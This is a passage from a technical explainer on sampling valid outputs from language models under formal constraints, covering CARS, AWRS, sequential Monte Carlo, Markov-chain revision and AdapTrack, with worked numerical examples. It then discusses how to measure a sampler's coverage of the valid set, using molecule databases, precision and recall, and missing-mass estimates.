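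Each quality average covers only the constraints that the method satisfied, so Ctrl-G's scores leave out most of the large constraints. Sun and Meel attribute Ctrl-G's slight lead over NFA-LM to its exact values. Ctrl-G's easier set of constraints is a more likely explanation, because NFA-LM's errors were tiny wherever they could be checked. For Gemma, the exact calculation finished in time on 232 of the 500 constraints, and NFA-LM's largest relative error at any prefix was 0.00315. Scoring both methods on only the constraints that Ctrl-G completed would show which explanation is right.

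The comparison with XGrammar is fairer because both methods satisfied all 500 constraints. NFA-LM scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher but took about ten times as long. In one example, a keyword had to appear on both sides of "and". With masking, the model wrote a sentence that didn't meet the rule, repeated "end" dozens of times, and then added "and uses" near the length limit. With NFA-LM, it wrote a normal sentence with "uses" in both halves.

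The prompts for the constrained methods listed the keywords but not the constraint, so under masking the model could not plan for it. A developer would normally include the constraint in the prompt, which might narrow the difference in quality but would also complicate the use of a hidden Markov model. Zhang and colleagues note in their work on GeLaTo that their justification for multiplying the two models' values fails once the language model has been trained to follow the constraint in its prompt. In that case, they used a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token probabilities.

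### The gap between the two models

All these guarantees compare NFA-LM with exact calculation in the hidden Markov model. Sun and Meel state that they don't bound the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model. That difference could be large, because the hidden state has to carry all the information that the beginning of an output gives about its end. It can carry at most seven bits with 128 states, and only fourteen with 16,384.

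In the five-bit example, suppose the language model picks A or B at the start and never switches, but the hidden Markov model has learned a switching probability of 0.2. Both models give a first 0 a probability of 0.7. The true future validity after a first 0 is 0.444, but the hidden Markov model estimates it as 0.322. As a result, the guided sampler gives 00000 a probability of 0.429, compared with 0.509 under the conditional target and 0.7 under masking. Guidance therefore reduces the distance to the target from 0.191 to 0.080, and a more accurate calculation in the same hidden Markov model wouldn't reduce it further.

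One way to measure the gap between the two models is to estimate their KL divergence by drawing new outputs from the language model and averaging the log ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to them. Zhang and colleagues tracked a related quantity while training GeLaTo's hidden Markov model. As that model assigned higher probabilities to GPT-2's outputs, the guided text became more similar to reference sentences.

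But the divergence depends mostly on common outputs, and valid ones may be rare. Suppose a group of valid outputs has a total probability of 0.001, but the hidden Markov model assigns it 0.0001. This adds only about 0.0014 to the divergence, yet the guided sampler may produce these outputs only a tenth as often as it should.

A more direct test is to run rollouts from the language model at individual prefixes and check the ratios between candidate tokens' future validities. When a future validity is 0.1, estimating it with a typical relative error of 10% takes about 900 rollouts per candidate, so the test is practical for a few prefixes but not for rare events.

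For whole outputs, the formula that uses masked outputs to estimate the distance also works with guided ones. The weight w(x) is then p(x)/g(x), where g(x) is the probability that the guided sampler produces x. The sampler has already computed both probabilities step by step. In the example, w is 0.725 for 00000 and 0.525 for every string that begins with 1. The average weight is 0.611 and the distance is 0.080, as before.

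As with masking, this estimate can fail if the guided samples miss valid outputs that the language model often produces. Comparing the samples with free generation can reveal the problem. For small languages, a program can instead calculate each string's probability under both distributions, as Nie and colleagues did for masking. Sun and Meel report none of these measurements, so the distance between NFA-LM's outputs and the language model's own valid outputs is unknown.

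## Drawing valid outputs by rejecting, reweighting or revising samples

To correct masking one token at a time, a program must estimate before each choice how likely the output is to end up valid. It can instead generate outputs from the language model, with or without a mask, and discard, weight or partly rewrite them so that the results follow the conditional target. This approach needs no trained predictor, but the model must generate more tokens for each final output.

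### Rejecting until an output passes

Rejection sampling draws outputs from the unconstrained model until one passes the check, then returns that output. Each attempt produces a given valid output x with probability p(x) and succeeds with probability Z, the valid mass. The returned output is therefore x with probability p(x)/Z, which is the conditional target. The method is exact for any checker, even one that works only on finished outputs.

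Rejection sampling takes an average of 1/Z attempts per valid output. That is 1.9 attempts for the uniform five-bit model, about 250 for Llama's database test scripts and about ten million for Qwen3-8B on the bracket task. If the checker works on prefixes, the program can abandon an output at its first error, which saves tokens but doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

Plain rejection repeats its mistakes. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, avoid this with a method called CARS, which records dead ends in a tree of prefixes. For each prefix s in the tree, CARS stores A(s), the probability that the model, continuing from s, avoids every dead end recorded so far. All values start at 1. CARS draws the next token y with probability

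p(y | s) × A(sy) / A(s)

Suppose the uniform five-bit model, for which 00000 and every string that begins with 1 are valid, first produces 00101. Ordinary adaptive rejection records only the dead end 001. CARS also checks which tokens the mask forbids at each earlier prefix, so it records 01 as well. The two dead ends hold 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 of the probability, which leaves 5/8 at the empty prefix. The next attempt succeeds with probability (17/32)/(5/8) = 85%, compared with 61% if only 001 had been recorded and 53% without any record. CARS also learns from valid outputs. For example, drawing 00000 reveals all four dead ends, so no later attempt fails.

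The accepted outputs stay exact throughout, because each attempt produces a valid output x with probability p(x) divided by the current value at the empty prefix, which is the same for every valid output. ASAp keeps a similar tree, but it samples under the mask and returns every output, so its early outputs are distorted.

CARS also provides an upper bound on the valid mass and an unbiased estimate of it. The upper bound is the value at the empty prefix, which has no sampling error because it excludes only outputs known to be invalid. For the estimate, a tester can make a fixed number of attempts, score each success with the value at the empty prefix just before that draw and each failure 0, and average the scores.

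The table gives the number of generations that each method needed:

| Task | Plain rejection | Adaptive rejection | CARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 XML files for testing a parser | more than 2,000 | more than 2,000 | 440 |
| 100 new molecules of a given class | 793 | 220 | 183 |
| One SQL query for each of 1,034 questions | 2,126 | 1,435 | 1,146 |

CARS helps most when the model often produces invalid outputs and the grammar allows few tokens at each position. In one program-writing task, the grammar allowed only one first token out of 128,256, and one query to the mask removed all the others. On the SQL queries, about half the unconstrained outputs were already valid, so CARS had less to remove.

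CARS works poorly when errors appear late and share no prefix. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a huge number of 19-token beginnings. For database test scripts with the grammar in the prompt, CARS failed to produce 100 valid outputs in 2,000 attempts, while a reduced version that records only forbidden first tokens succeeded with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. CARS records those tokens too, so its success rate can't be lower than the reduced version's at any step, and the difference was probably due to chance.

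### Checking one token at a time

Masking normally checks the whole vocabulary at every step, which takes too long if each check means running a slow program, such as a simulator. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive rejection to single tokens instead. The method, AWRS, draws a token and checks it. If the token fails, AWRS removes it, rescales the probabilities of the others and draws again. It usually accepts a token within two or three checks, and the accepted token follows exactly the same distribution as under masking. On a pattern-matching task, AWRS reduced the time per output from 6.91 to 0.13 seconds.

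The outputs still have masking's distortion. To correct it with importance weights, one needs the feasible mass at each step, and AWRS hasn't added up the allowed tokens. It therefore keeps drawing until a second token passes (which may be the same as the first) and computes

estimate = (1 − total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (1 + number of tokens rejected in both rounds)

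After a first 0 in the uniform five-bit example, 0 is allowed and 1 is not. The estimate is 1 if AWRS draws 0 twice in a row (probability 1/4), 1/2 if it draws 0 and then 1 (probability 1/4), and 1/4 if it draws 1 first (probability 1/2). The average is 1/2, the true feasible mass.

### Running several weighted outputs side by side

Sequential Monte Carlo works on several partial outputs, called particles, at the same time. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for steering language models. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use this version:

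1. Start N particles with the empty prefix and a weight of 1.
2. Extend each unfinished particle by one token under the mask.
3. Multiply its weight by the feasible mass at that step. If a slower check rejects the new prefix, set the weight to 0.
4. If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold such as N/3, resample: draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and give each the average weight.
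5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all particles are complete, then draw one in proportion to its weight.

In the uniform five-bit example, suppose one particle starts with 0 and another with 1. The first must continue with four zeros, and each of these steps halves its weight, so it ends at 1/16. The second keeps its weight of 1. Dividing both weights by their total, 17/16, gives 1/17 and 16/17, the exact probabilities of starting with 0 and with 1 under the conditional target.

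But the two particles start with different bits in only half of all runs. In a quarter of runs both start with 0 and the program always returns 00000, and in the remaining quarter both start with 1 and it never does. Over all runs, the probability of 00000 is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/17 = 27.9%, compared with 5.9% under the target and 50% under masking. With ten particles and no resampling, the probability is 7.2%.

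The average of the final weights from the same run estimates the valid mass. In the example, this average is 1/16, 17/32 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its expected value is 17/32. Without resampling, the average is the masked estimator described earlier. Resampling preserves the total weight, so the estimate remains unbiased. The choice of an output is biased only because the program divides by a total that varies from run to run. With several runs, it is therefore better to pool the particles with their original weights than to draw one output from each run.

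Loula and colleagues point out that the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the masked distribution. In the 21-bit example, masked sampling starts with 0 in 999 of 1,000 draws, but strings starting with 1 hold nearly all the valid probability mass. The divergence is about 6.9, so about a thousand particles are needed. Resampling can't help if every particle starts with 0, because it only copies existing prefixes.

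Loula and colleagues tested ten particles on four tasks, using Llama models with 8 billion parameters and, for data science, 70 billion. Each task had a slower check in addition to any grammar. These checks simulated a plan, validated partial molecules, ran unfinished code on a test case, or looked up whether a column belongs to a table. The scores are shares of correct answers, except for molecules, where the score measures how drug-like they are:

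| Task | Unconstrained | Masking | Particles with the slower check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating the goal of a plan | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Data-science code | 0.213 | no grammar used | 0.407 |
| SQL queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

On SQL, reweighting masked outputs, without resampling or the slower check, raised the score from 0.559 to 0.597, which is more than half of the gain over masking. On molecules it raised the score from 0.189 to 0.228, only a tenth of the gain, and on plans it made no real difference. On three of the tasks, resampling did at least as well as using ten times as many particles without resampling. In the data-science task, the slower check looks only for crashes, but it runs the program on the same test cases that determine the score, so a user without test cases is unlikely to see that gain.

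Lipkin and colleagues ran five particles with AWRS. On documents that had to follow a JSON schema, the score rose from 0.781 with masking alone to 0.903, but generation took 2.8 times as long. On SQL, the particles scored 0.608 in 5.3 seconds per question, while generating ten unconstrained outputs and discarding the invalid ones scored 0.600 in 2.8 seconds. When the model already follows the rule fairly often, simple rejection does about as well in less time.

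Length limits cause failures that adding particles doesn't fix. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* tested function calls in JSON with a limit of 128 tokens. With an ordinary mask, 95.3% of outputs met the constraint with four particles and 95.4% with sixteen, because the mask allows prefixes that can't be completed within the limit. A mask that accounted for the remaining length reached 100%, as did the proposals built from hidden Markov models.

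### Revising one valid output

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain whose states are complete, valid outputs. The program generates a first output x under the mask. It then cuts x at a random point, regenerates the rest under the mask to get a proposal y, and moves to y with probability

min(1, [p(y) × g(x | y)] / [p(x) × g(y | x)])

Here g(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x, summed over all the cuts that could lead from x to y. If the program rejects y, it keeps x for that step. The formula uses the model's own probabilities because the unknown valid mass would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

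If every cut is at the beginning, the fraction simplifies to w(y)/w(x), where w is the product of the feasible masses along an output. In the uniform five-bit example, a move from 00000 to a string that begins with 1 is always accepted, and the reverse move is accepted one time in sixteen. The distance to the target starts at 0.441, the same as for masking, and is multiplied by 15/32 at each step. It is 0.207 after one step, 0.010 after five and 0.0002 after ten. Picking from ten particles takes roughly as much generation as ten steps and leaves a distance of 0.013, but particles can run in parallel, while the steps of a chain must run one after another.

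Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that, if a cut at the beginning is always possible, the distance never increases from one step to the next and eventually reaches zero. The theorem doesn't bound how quickly this happens. In the 21-bit example, about 99% of chains would still be at the all-zero string after ten steps.

One experiment compared three ways of choosing where to cut a sample before regenerating the rest, using 36 problems, most of them about writing small formulas. After ten steps, the KL divergence was smaller than with masking by an average factor of 2.1 for uniformly random cuts, 2.4 for cuts where the model was uncertain, and 5.1 for complete restarts.

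They also generated test files for a database program and ran a fuzzer, a tool that mutates inputs to find bugs, on them for an hour. Starting from 100 masked outputs, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the program's branches. With ten chain steps per file, it reached 32.4% to 33.7%. But among the three variants, those with higher branch coverage diverged more from the target. More varied test files are useful even if they don't match the target, so branch coverage is weak evidence that a sampler is faithful. In Parys and colleagues' XML test, files from CARS reached about 7,985 lines of the parser's code, files from the Markov chain 7,965 and masked files 7,115.

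A chain of ten steps takes up to eleven generations per output. Plain rejection is exact and takes ten generations on average when valid outputs have a total probability of 0.1, so a chain is worth considering only when valid outputs are rarer than that.

### Going back on a choice

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the decoder delete part of what it has generated and write something else. In the paper's example, a model tries to call the function matrix_rank, which the installed version of a software library no longer has. Masking alone allows "matrix_" and only then blocks "rank", so the model produces matrix_power 57.7% of the time, even though the unconstrained model gives that function a probability of 0.2%.

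Like ASAp, AdapTrack starts with an estimate of 1 for every new prefix and lowers the estimates as the mask forbids tokens. After each step, it recalculates the probability of every earlier choice. If the probability changes from b to b′, AdapTrack keeps the choice with probability b′/b and otherwise switches to a different token. In the example, the probability of "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps it 0.9% of the time.

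In the uniform five-bit example, an output starts with 0 half the time. As each further position reveals a forbidden 1, AdapTrack keeps that first 0 with probability 2/3, then 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. The product of these four probabilities and 1/2 is exactly 1/17.

Li and colleagues prove only that every output AdapTrack returns is valid and that the outputs explored during decoding have the correct relative probabilities. Unexplored prefixes keep an estimated valid share of 1, so AdapTrack chooses them too often. With a uniform model and the three-bit rule that allows only 100, 010 and 001, the conditional target gives each string a probability of 1/3, while masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2. Working through every possible run of AdapTrack gives 100 a probability of 5/18, or 27.8%. This error is a third as large as masking's and in the opposite direction.

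The researchers built a test to provoke the problem, using 419 functions whose names had gained a prefix in a new version of TensorFlow. DeepSeek Coder's first answer was right 11.0% of the time with masking and 50.6% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files, Qwen2.5 Coder scored 35.6% with masking and 49.3% with AdapTrack. Gains on general programming problems were smaller, and on one of the two benchmarks, two of the four models did better without any constraint. The type checker evidently rejected some correct programs, an error that no sampler can fix.

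### Choosing a method and noticing when it fails

A short run of free generation gives a rough idea of the valid mass, and the choice can start from there.

| Valid mass | Constraint | Method | Exact? | Generations per output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above about 0.1 | Any checker, even for finished outputs only | Plain rejection | Yes | 1/Z on average |
| Lower, with many outputs needed from one prompt | Fast mask, errors show early | CARS | Yes | Falls as the tree grows |
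| Very low | Mask plus slower checks on prefixes | Particles | No, but the error shrinks with more particles | 5 to 50, in parallel |
| Very low | Slow checks on single tokens | Particles with AWRS | No, as above | 5 or more, in parallel |
| Very low, with little memory | Fast mask | Markov chain | No, but the error shrinks with more steps | About 10, one after another |
| Low, with one answer needed | Fast mask, errors show soon after the wrong choice | AdapTrack | No | One, plus the text it rewrites |

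The clearest sign of trouble in a particle method is a single particle that holds nearly all the weight, which makes the effective sample size close to 1. Resampling can hide this by giving every copy the same weight, so it helps to check whether all the final outputs begin the same way. Estimates of the valid mass that differ by orders of magnitude between runs indicate the same problem.

A Markov chain can stay on the same output for two reasons. It may reject nearly every proposal because the current output has an unusually large weight, or it may keep proposing the output it already has. Most chains do the latter in the 21-bit example, where the acceptance rate would be 100%. The program should therefore record how often the output changes and run several chains from separate starting points.

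When rejection sampling fails, it returns no output, so the failure is easy to see. Under CARS, if the value at the empty prefix stays close to 1 while every attempt fails, the errors are too scattered to remove. Any evaluation that limits the number of attempts should report how many prompts reached the limit. Leaving those prompts out would bias the evaluation toward prompts where the model follows the rule most easily.

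## Measuring coverage when the valid set is known

A sampler that returns only valid outputs can still return the same few repeatedly. When a program can list or count the valid outputs, a tester can check for this directly by computing count coverage, the share of valid outputs drawn so far. Count coverage depends heavily on the number of draws, so it means little without a benchmark for the same number of draws.

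### What an ideal sampler would cover

Suppose there are N valid outputs and a sampler draws each with probability 1/N. One draw misses a given output with probability 1 − 1/N, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. The average coverage is therefore

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

If the number of draws equals the number of outputs, the draws cover only about 63% of a large set, because many are repeats. Seeing all N outputs takes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) draws on average, which is about 58 draws for 17 strings.

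No sampler with independent draws produces more distinct valid outputs on average than one that samples uniformly from the valid set. If valid output i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of distinct valid outputs in n draws is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over the valid set. Moving probability from a common output to a rarer one raises this sum until their probabilities are equal.

The table applies this to the 17 valid strings of the five-bit example, where the skewed model emits 0 with probability 0.9.

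| Sampler | Distinct strings after 17 draws | After 100 draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over the valid strings | 10.9 (64%) | 17.0 (99.8%) |
| Masking with the uniform model | 7.7 (45%) | 16.3 (96%) |
| Conditional target of the skewed model | 2.6 (15%) | 5.3 (31%) |

Every draw in the table is valid, but a validity rate of 100% doesn't measure coverage. The sampler in the last row reproduces the model's proportions exactly and has the lowest coverage. Correcting the distortion that masking introduces can reduce coverage, as it would on Qwen3-8B's bracket task, where the conditional target puts almost all its probability on the empty string.

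The number of distinct strings found also varies by chance between runs. After 17 uniform draws, its standard deviation is 1.3, so finding 9 or 10 in one run is not evidence of uneven sampling.

### A list of 975 million molecules

The clearest large test used GDB-13, a list of about 975 million small molecules with up to 13 atoms other than hydrogen, which chemists enumerated by fixed rules. In *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models*, Arús-Pous, Blaschke and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent neural network, an older type of sequence model, on a random million of these molecules, written as text. They then drew 2 billion strings from the model and checked which molecules on the list appeared. The training set was only 0.1% of the list, so memorising it could not produce high coverage.

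The model generated 68.9% of the molecules on the list, while an ideal sampler would generate 87.1% with the same number of draws. Chance changes the ideal figure by only about 9,000 molecules, which is too few to explain the gap. More than 96.5% of the strings were valid throughout training, while coverage rose from about 54% early on to a peak of 69.2%, so tracking validity alone would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

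To find out which molecules the method systematically misses, the researchers trained 25 models on different random samples and drew 2 billion strings from each. On average, a molecule appeared in 17.1 of the 25 runs, compared with 21.8 for an ideal sampler. About 5.7 million molecules never appeared, although the probability that an ideal sampler would miss a given molecule in all 25 runs is below 10⁻²². Molecules with four or more rings were especially rare. The text notation marks each ring with a pair of matching digits, and the higher digits are uncommon in the training data and hard to place correctly.

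The notation also allows many spellings of the same molecule. Arús-Pous, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Randomized SMILES strings improve the quality of molecular generative models*, gave the model a new random spelling of each molecule in every pass through the training data. The table compares this with using one standard spelling, again with 2 billion draws:

| Training molecules | Spelling | Valid strings | Draws on the list | Coverage |
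| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | Standard | 99.4% | 86.1% | 72.8% |
| 1,000,000 | Random | 99.9% | 92.5% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 | Standard | 90.5% | 42.6% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | Random | 97.4% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| 1,000 | Standard | 50.4% | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | Random | 81.2% | 27.6% | 34.1% |

The coverage curve can show how much of a shortfall comes from draws outside the list and how much from uneven sampling. With a million training molecules and standard spelling, 86.1% of the draws were on the list. An ideal sampler with only that many draws would cover 82.9% of the list. Draws outside the list therefore account for 4.2 of the 14.3 percentage points between the model and the ideal, and uneven sampling accounts for the other 10.1. With random spellings, each cause accounts for only about 2 points.

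These percentages depend on the rules that define the list. *Representative Random Sampling of Chemical Space* (2025) estimates that about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ molecules would qualify without GDB-13's extra filters. The best model in the table covered less than a millionth of that larger set.

In *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database of drug-like molecules by generative artificial intelligence*, Buehler, Javor and Reymond (2026) sampled a set of molecules too large to list. They generated 12 billion distinct molecules, or about 0.04% of an estimated 32 trillion. Nearly all of that estimate comes from extrapolating the number of molecules per skeleton (the pattern of connections between atoms) to molecules of 18 to 20 atoms. Coverage was much higher when counted by skeleton, as their recurrent networks alone reached 99.8% of the 26.9 million permitted skeletons.

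When every sampler's coverage is close to zero, the number of repeats is more informative than coverage. Repeats made up 9.1% of the recurrent network's valid 20-atom molecules, compared with about 0.007% expected from an ideal sampler over the estimated 28 trillion molecules of that size. Part of the difference probably comes from the training data, which Buehler and his colleagues built from 300 draws per skeleton, regardless of how many molecules each skeleton allows.

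In such large sets, a model can also score high on uniqueness and novelty but still have poor coverage. *An evaluation of unconditional 3D molecular generation methods* (2025) found that up to 95.2% of the generated molecules were valid, unique and new, but that the methods did not appear to explore the whole space of their training data.

### Language models with known answer sets

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked ten models to name or write about a well-known member of a profession. They used six prompt formats and drew 100 answers per model and format, which gives 6,000 draws per profession, and compared the names with Wikipedia lists. The last column of the table applies the coverage curve to 6,000 uniform draws:

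| Profession | Names on the list | Coverage by all models together | Ideal sampler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 24% | 100% |
| Chemist | 670 | 23% | 100% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 18% | 100% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 6% | 99.6% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 6% | 91% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 2% | 70% |

Here the ideal sampler gives an upper bound on coverage rather than a target, because the prompts ask for someone well known and a uniform draw from a list of 4,983 composers would usually return an obscure one. But fame alone doesn't explain the models' choices. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles about a physicist, and no model ever mentioned the film composer John Williams.

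Kirsten and colleagues describe their figures as upper bounds on coverage of all valid answers, because the Wikipedia lists are incomplete. The figures are upper bounds only if the models cover the missing people no better than the listed ones. This is plausible, since the missing people are probably less famous, but it can't be confirmed from the lists.

Raising Gemini 3's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 had little effect. It changed the wording of a story about a chemist, but the chemist was still Antoine Lavoisier. Ten separate answers to the same prompt contained 2.9 different valid names on average. Asking for a different person each time within one conversation raised this to 8.2, and listing the names already used and forbidding them, in a fresh conversation each time, raised it to 7.8.

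These protocols need a different benchmark because their draws are not independent. A sampler that never repeats an output covers n/N of the set after n draws, which is above the curve. Combining models can also change the ranking of the protocols. Over all prompts and models, forbidding used names produced 275 distinct names and asking for someone else produced 511, because the explicit bans led different models to name the same less famous people.

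*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) also found that high validity can come with low variety, using 22 tasks built so that a program could check each answer. Models trained to follow instructions gave valid answers more than 70% of the time. Without examples in the prompt, however, 100 draws contained only 5 or 6 distinct valid answers for the Qwen and Gemma models and 24 for Llama. The researchers compared answers by exact text, so two spellings of one answer counted as two, and the true variety may be lower.

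Coverage scores are hard to average across questions with different numbers of answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) measures the fraction of known answers that appear in 100 responses, using 40 questions with at least 20 known answers each, such as naming a US state. This type of question comes from an earlier benchmark, CoverageQA. An ideal sampler, which picks each answer with equal probability, would score on average 99.4% on a question with 20 answers, 86.7% with 50 and 39.4% with 200. Dividing each score by the ideal sampler's score on the same question makes the results comparable.

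The ideal value also depends on how the tester collects the responses. In *Verbalized Sampling*, each model call returns a list of 20 candidates. If every list contained 20 different states chosen at random, five lists would cover 92.2% of the 50 states on average, while 100 separate random draws would cover 86.7%. A method that asks for lists therefore starts with an advantage unrelated to the model's distribution over states.

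*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) defines a score called diversity coverage, which adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total possible for the number of answers requested. If every answer is either right or wrong and the tester requests at least as many answers as there are right ones, this equals count coverage. With fewer requests, the two scores can differ widely. A model that names three different physicists in ten answers would score 30% on diversity coverage but cover only 0.3% of the Wikipedia list.

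Many systems generate a large pool of candidates and then select a few, so the pool's coverage limits what any selection method can achieve. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) measures this limit on ambiguous database questions, each with several correct interpretations. A candidate query covers an interpretation if it returns exactly the same result as the reference query. Four selection methods kept only 51% to 53% of the interpretations their pools contained, so much of the loss occurred after generation.

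### Precision and recall from reference samples

For stories, images and most other open-ended outputs, nobody can list the valid set, and a tester has only a sample of good examples. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced a pair of measures for this case. A generator that invents kinds of output absent from the examples loses precision, and one that leaves out kinds that are present loses recall. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) gives the usual definitions:

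precision = probability that a generated output is one the reference distribution can produce

recall = probability that a reference output is one the generator can produce

If the reference distribution can produce exactly the valid outputs, precision is the share of the generator's draws that are valid. Recall, unlike coverage, ignores how rarely the generator produces a valid output. The masked five-bit sampler has a recall of 1 because it can produce all 17 valid strings, even though 17 draws yield fewer than half of them.

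A finite sample never shows everything a distribution can produce, so *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) approximates it with neighbourhoods:

1. A neural network turns each reference output and each generated output into a vector, called an embedding, so that similar outputs have nearby vectors.
2. Around each reference vector, the program draws a sphere that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference vectors. Together, the spheres stand in for the valid set.
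3. Precision is the fraction of generated vectors inside at least one of these spheres.
4. For recall, the program draws spheres around the generated vectors in the same way and finds the fraction of reference vectors inside them.

A larger k makes every sphere bigger and raises both scores until they reach 1. Scores are comparable only when they are computed with the same k, embedding and sample sizes.

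Outliers can make the valid set look much too large. Suppose the reference outputs lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 13, and k is 1. The first four have spheres of radius 1, but the sphere around 13 has radius 10 and reaches from 3 to 23. Generated outputs at 7, 8, 9 and 10 all fall inside it, so precision is 100%, although none of them is close to a reference output. Recall is 0, because the spheres around the generated outputs reach only from 6 to 11. *Rarity Score* (2022) lists vulnerability to outliers as a drawback of precision and recall.

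In high-dimensional embeddings, a small difference in scale can also put precision near 1 and recall near 0. Suppose the reference vectors lie at random on a sphere of radius 1, and the generated vectors on a sphere of radius 0.9 with the same centre. In very many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so two reference vectors are about 1.41 apart, two generated vectors about 1.27, and a reference and a generated vector about 1.35. Each reference neighbourhood therefore has a radius of about 1.41 and contains the generated vectors, so precision is near 1. Each generated neighbourhood has a radius of about 1.27 and misses the reference vectors, so recall is near 0.

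With a generated sphere of radius 1.1, the two scores swap. One generator therefore appears accurate but narrow and the other varied but inaccurate, even though both are equally far from the reference outputs. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) shows this effect with such spheres for every k tested. More samples reduced the effect in 16 dimensions but made almost no visible difference above 64 dimensions.

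One way to calibrate such a score is to compare the model with a second sample of human outputs. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) counts a human response as covered if a model response lies within a fixed distance of it in the embedding space. It divides the model's coverage by the coverage of other humans' responses. Averaged over ten combinations of model and temperature, the ratio was 0.40 for unusual uses of an object, 0.43 for lists of unrelated words and 0.53 for Harry Potter fan fiction. For unusual uses, individual combinations ranged from 0.11 to 0.70. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, which uses the same framework, reports that the models' outputs stayed within the human range and that the regions they missed were mostly the less typical ones. The human comparison corrects for sample size, but both scores depend on which differences the embedding captures.

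### Why learning validity can cost breadth

A model that learns from examples what counts as valid may have to give up part of the valid set to avoid errors. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a formal version of this problem in 2024. An adversary picks an infinite set of strings, the target language, from a known list of candidates and reveals the strings one at a time, eventually revealing every one. After each string, the generator must produce one that the adversary has not yet revealed. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the target language. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates.

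A generator can succeed in this sense while missing many valid strings. Suppose one candidate contains all bit strings and, for every m, another contains all strings that begin with 0 but only the first m strings that begin with 1. A generator that produces only strings beginning with 0 always gives valid output, whichever candidate is the target, but it never produces a string that begins with 1.

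*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) studies two stricter goals. Exact breadth means that the generator can eventually produce every unseen string of the target and nothing else. Approximate breadth allows it to miss a finite number of strings. Neither goal is achievable in this example. The adversary first reveals strings from the candidate with m = 1. If the generator never settles on valid strings from that candidate, it fails for that target. If it does settle, the adversary moves to a larger m and repeats the process, revealing strings in an order that eventually includes every bit string. The full set of bit strings was therefore a possible target throughout, but the generator repeatedly left out infinitely many of its strings.

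*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) earlier proved such an impossibility for lists from which no algorithm can identify the target. The proof needed assumptions about the generator. For example, it assumed that a program can decide whether the generator could ever produce a given string. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) compares exact breadth with a looser goal, which permits errors forever as long as the generator's set differs less from the target than from any other candidate.

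Generators can still guarantee a fixed share of the target. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) puts the target's strings in a fixed order and measures the fraction of the first n that the generator ever produces. This fraction may keep rising and falling as n grows, so the lower density is defined as the limit of its low points and the upper density as the limit of its high points. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) notes that even the upper density can be zero for the original algorithm. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), the first positive result guaranteed a lower density of at least 1/8. No algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, because the adversary can usually reveal the earliest string that neither side has used and so take about half of the strings.

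Allowing some errors doesn't remove the conflict. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for every combination of error rate and density, some list of candidates permits that combination but no stricter one. Researchers don't yet know when a higher error rate allows more breadth.

These theorems all concern a generator that sees valid examples but cannot check its own outputs. A generator with a program that checks validity could go through all strings in order and output each one that passes, eventually reaching the whole valid set. The theorems therefore don't limit coverage under a known formal constraint, where the limits are the number of draws and how unevenly the sampler spreads them.

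## Estimating what has not been seen yet

For most tasks, nobody can list or count the valid outputs, so count coverage has no known denominator. The repeats in a sample still give some information about what is missing. If nearly every draw is new, much of the valid set is probably unseen, and if nearly every draw repeats an earlier one, few common outputs are left to find.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 valid draws and finds 400 distinct outputs. Of these, 250 appeared once, 60 appeared twice, and the other 90 appeared an average of seven times each. Below, n is the number of draws, f₁ is the number of outputs seen exactly once, f₂ is the number seen exactly twice, and so on.

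### The probability that the next draw is new

I. J. Good published the standard estimate of missing mass in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n = 250 / 1,000 = 25%

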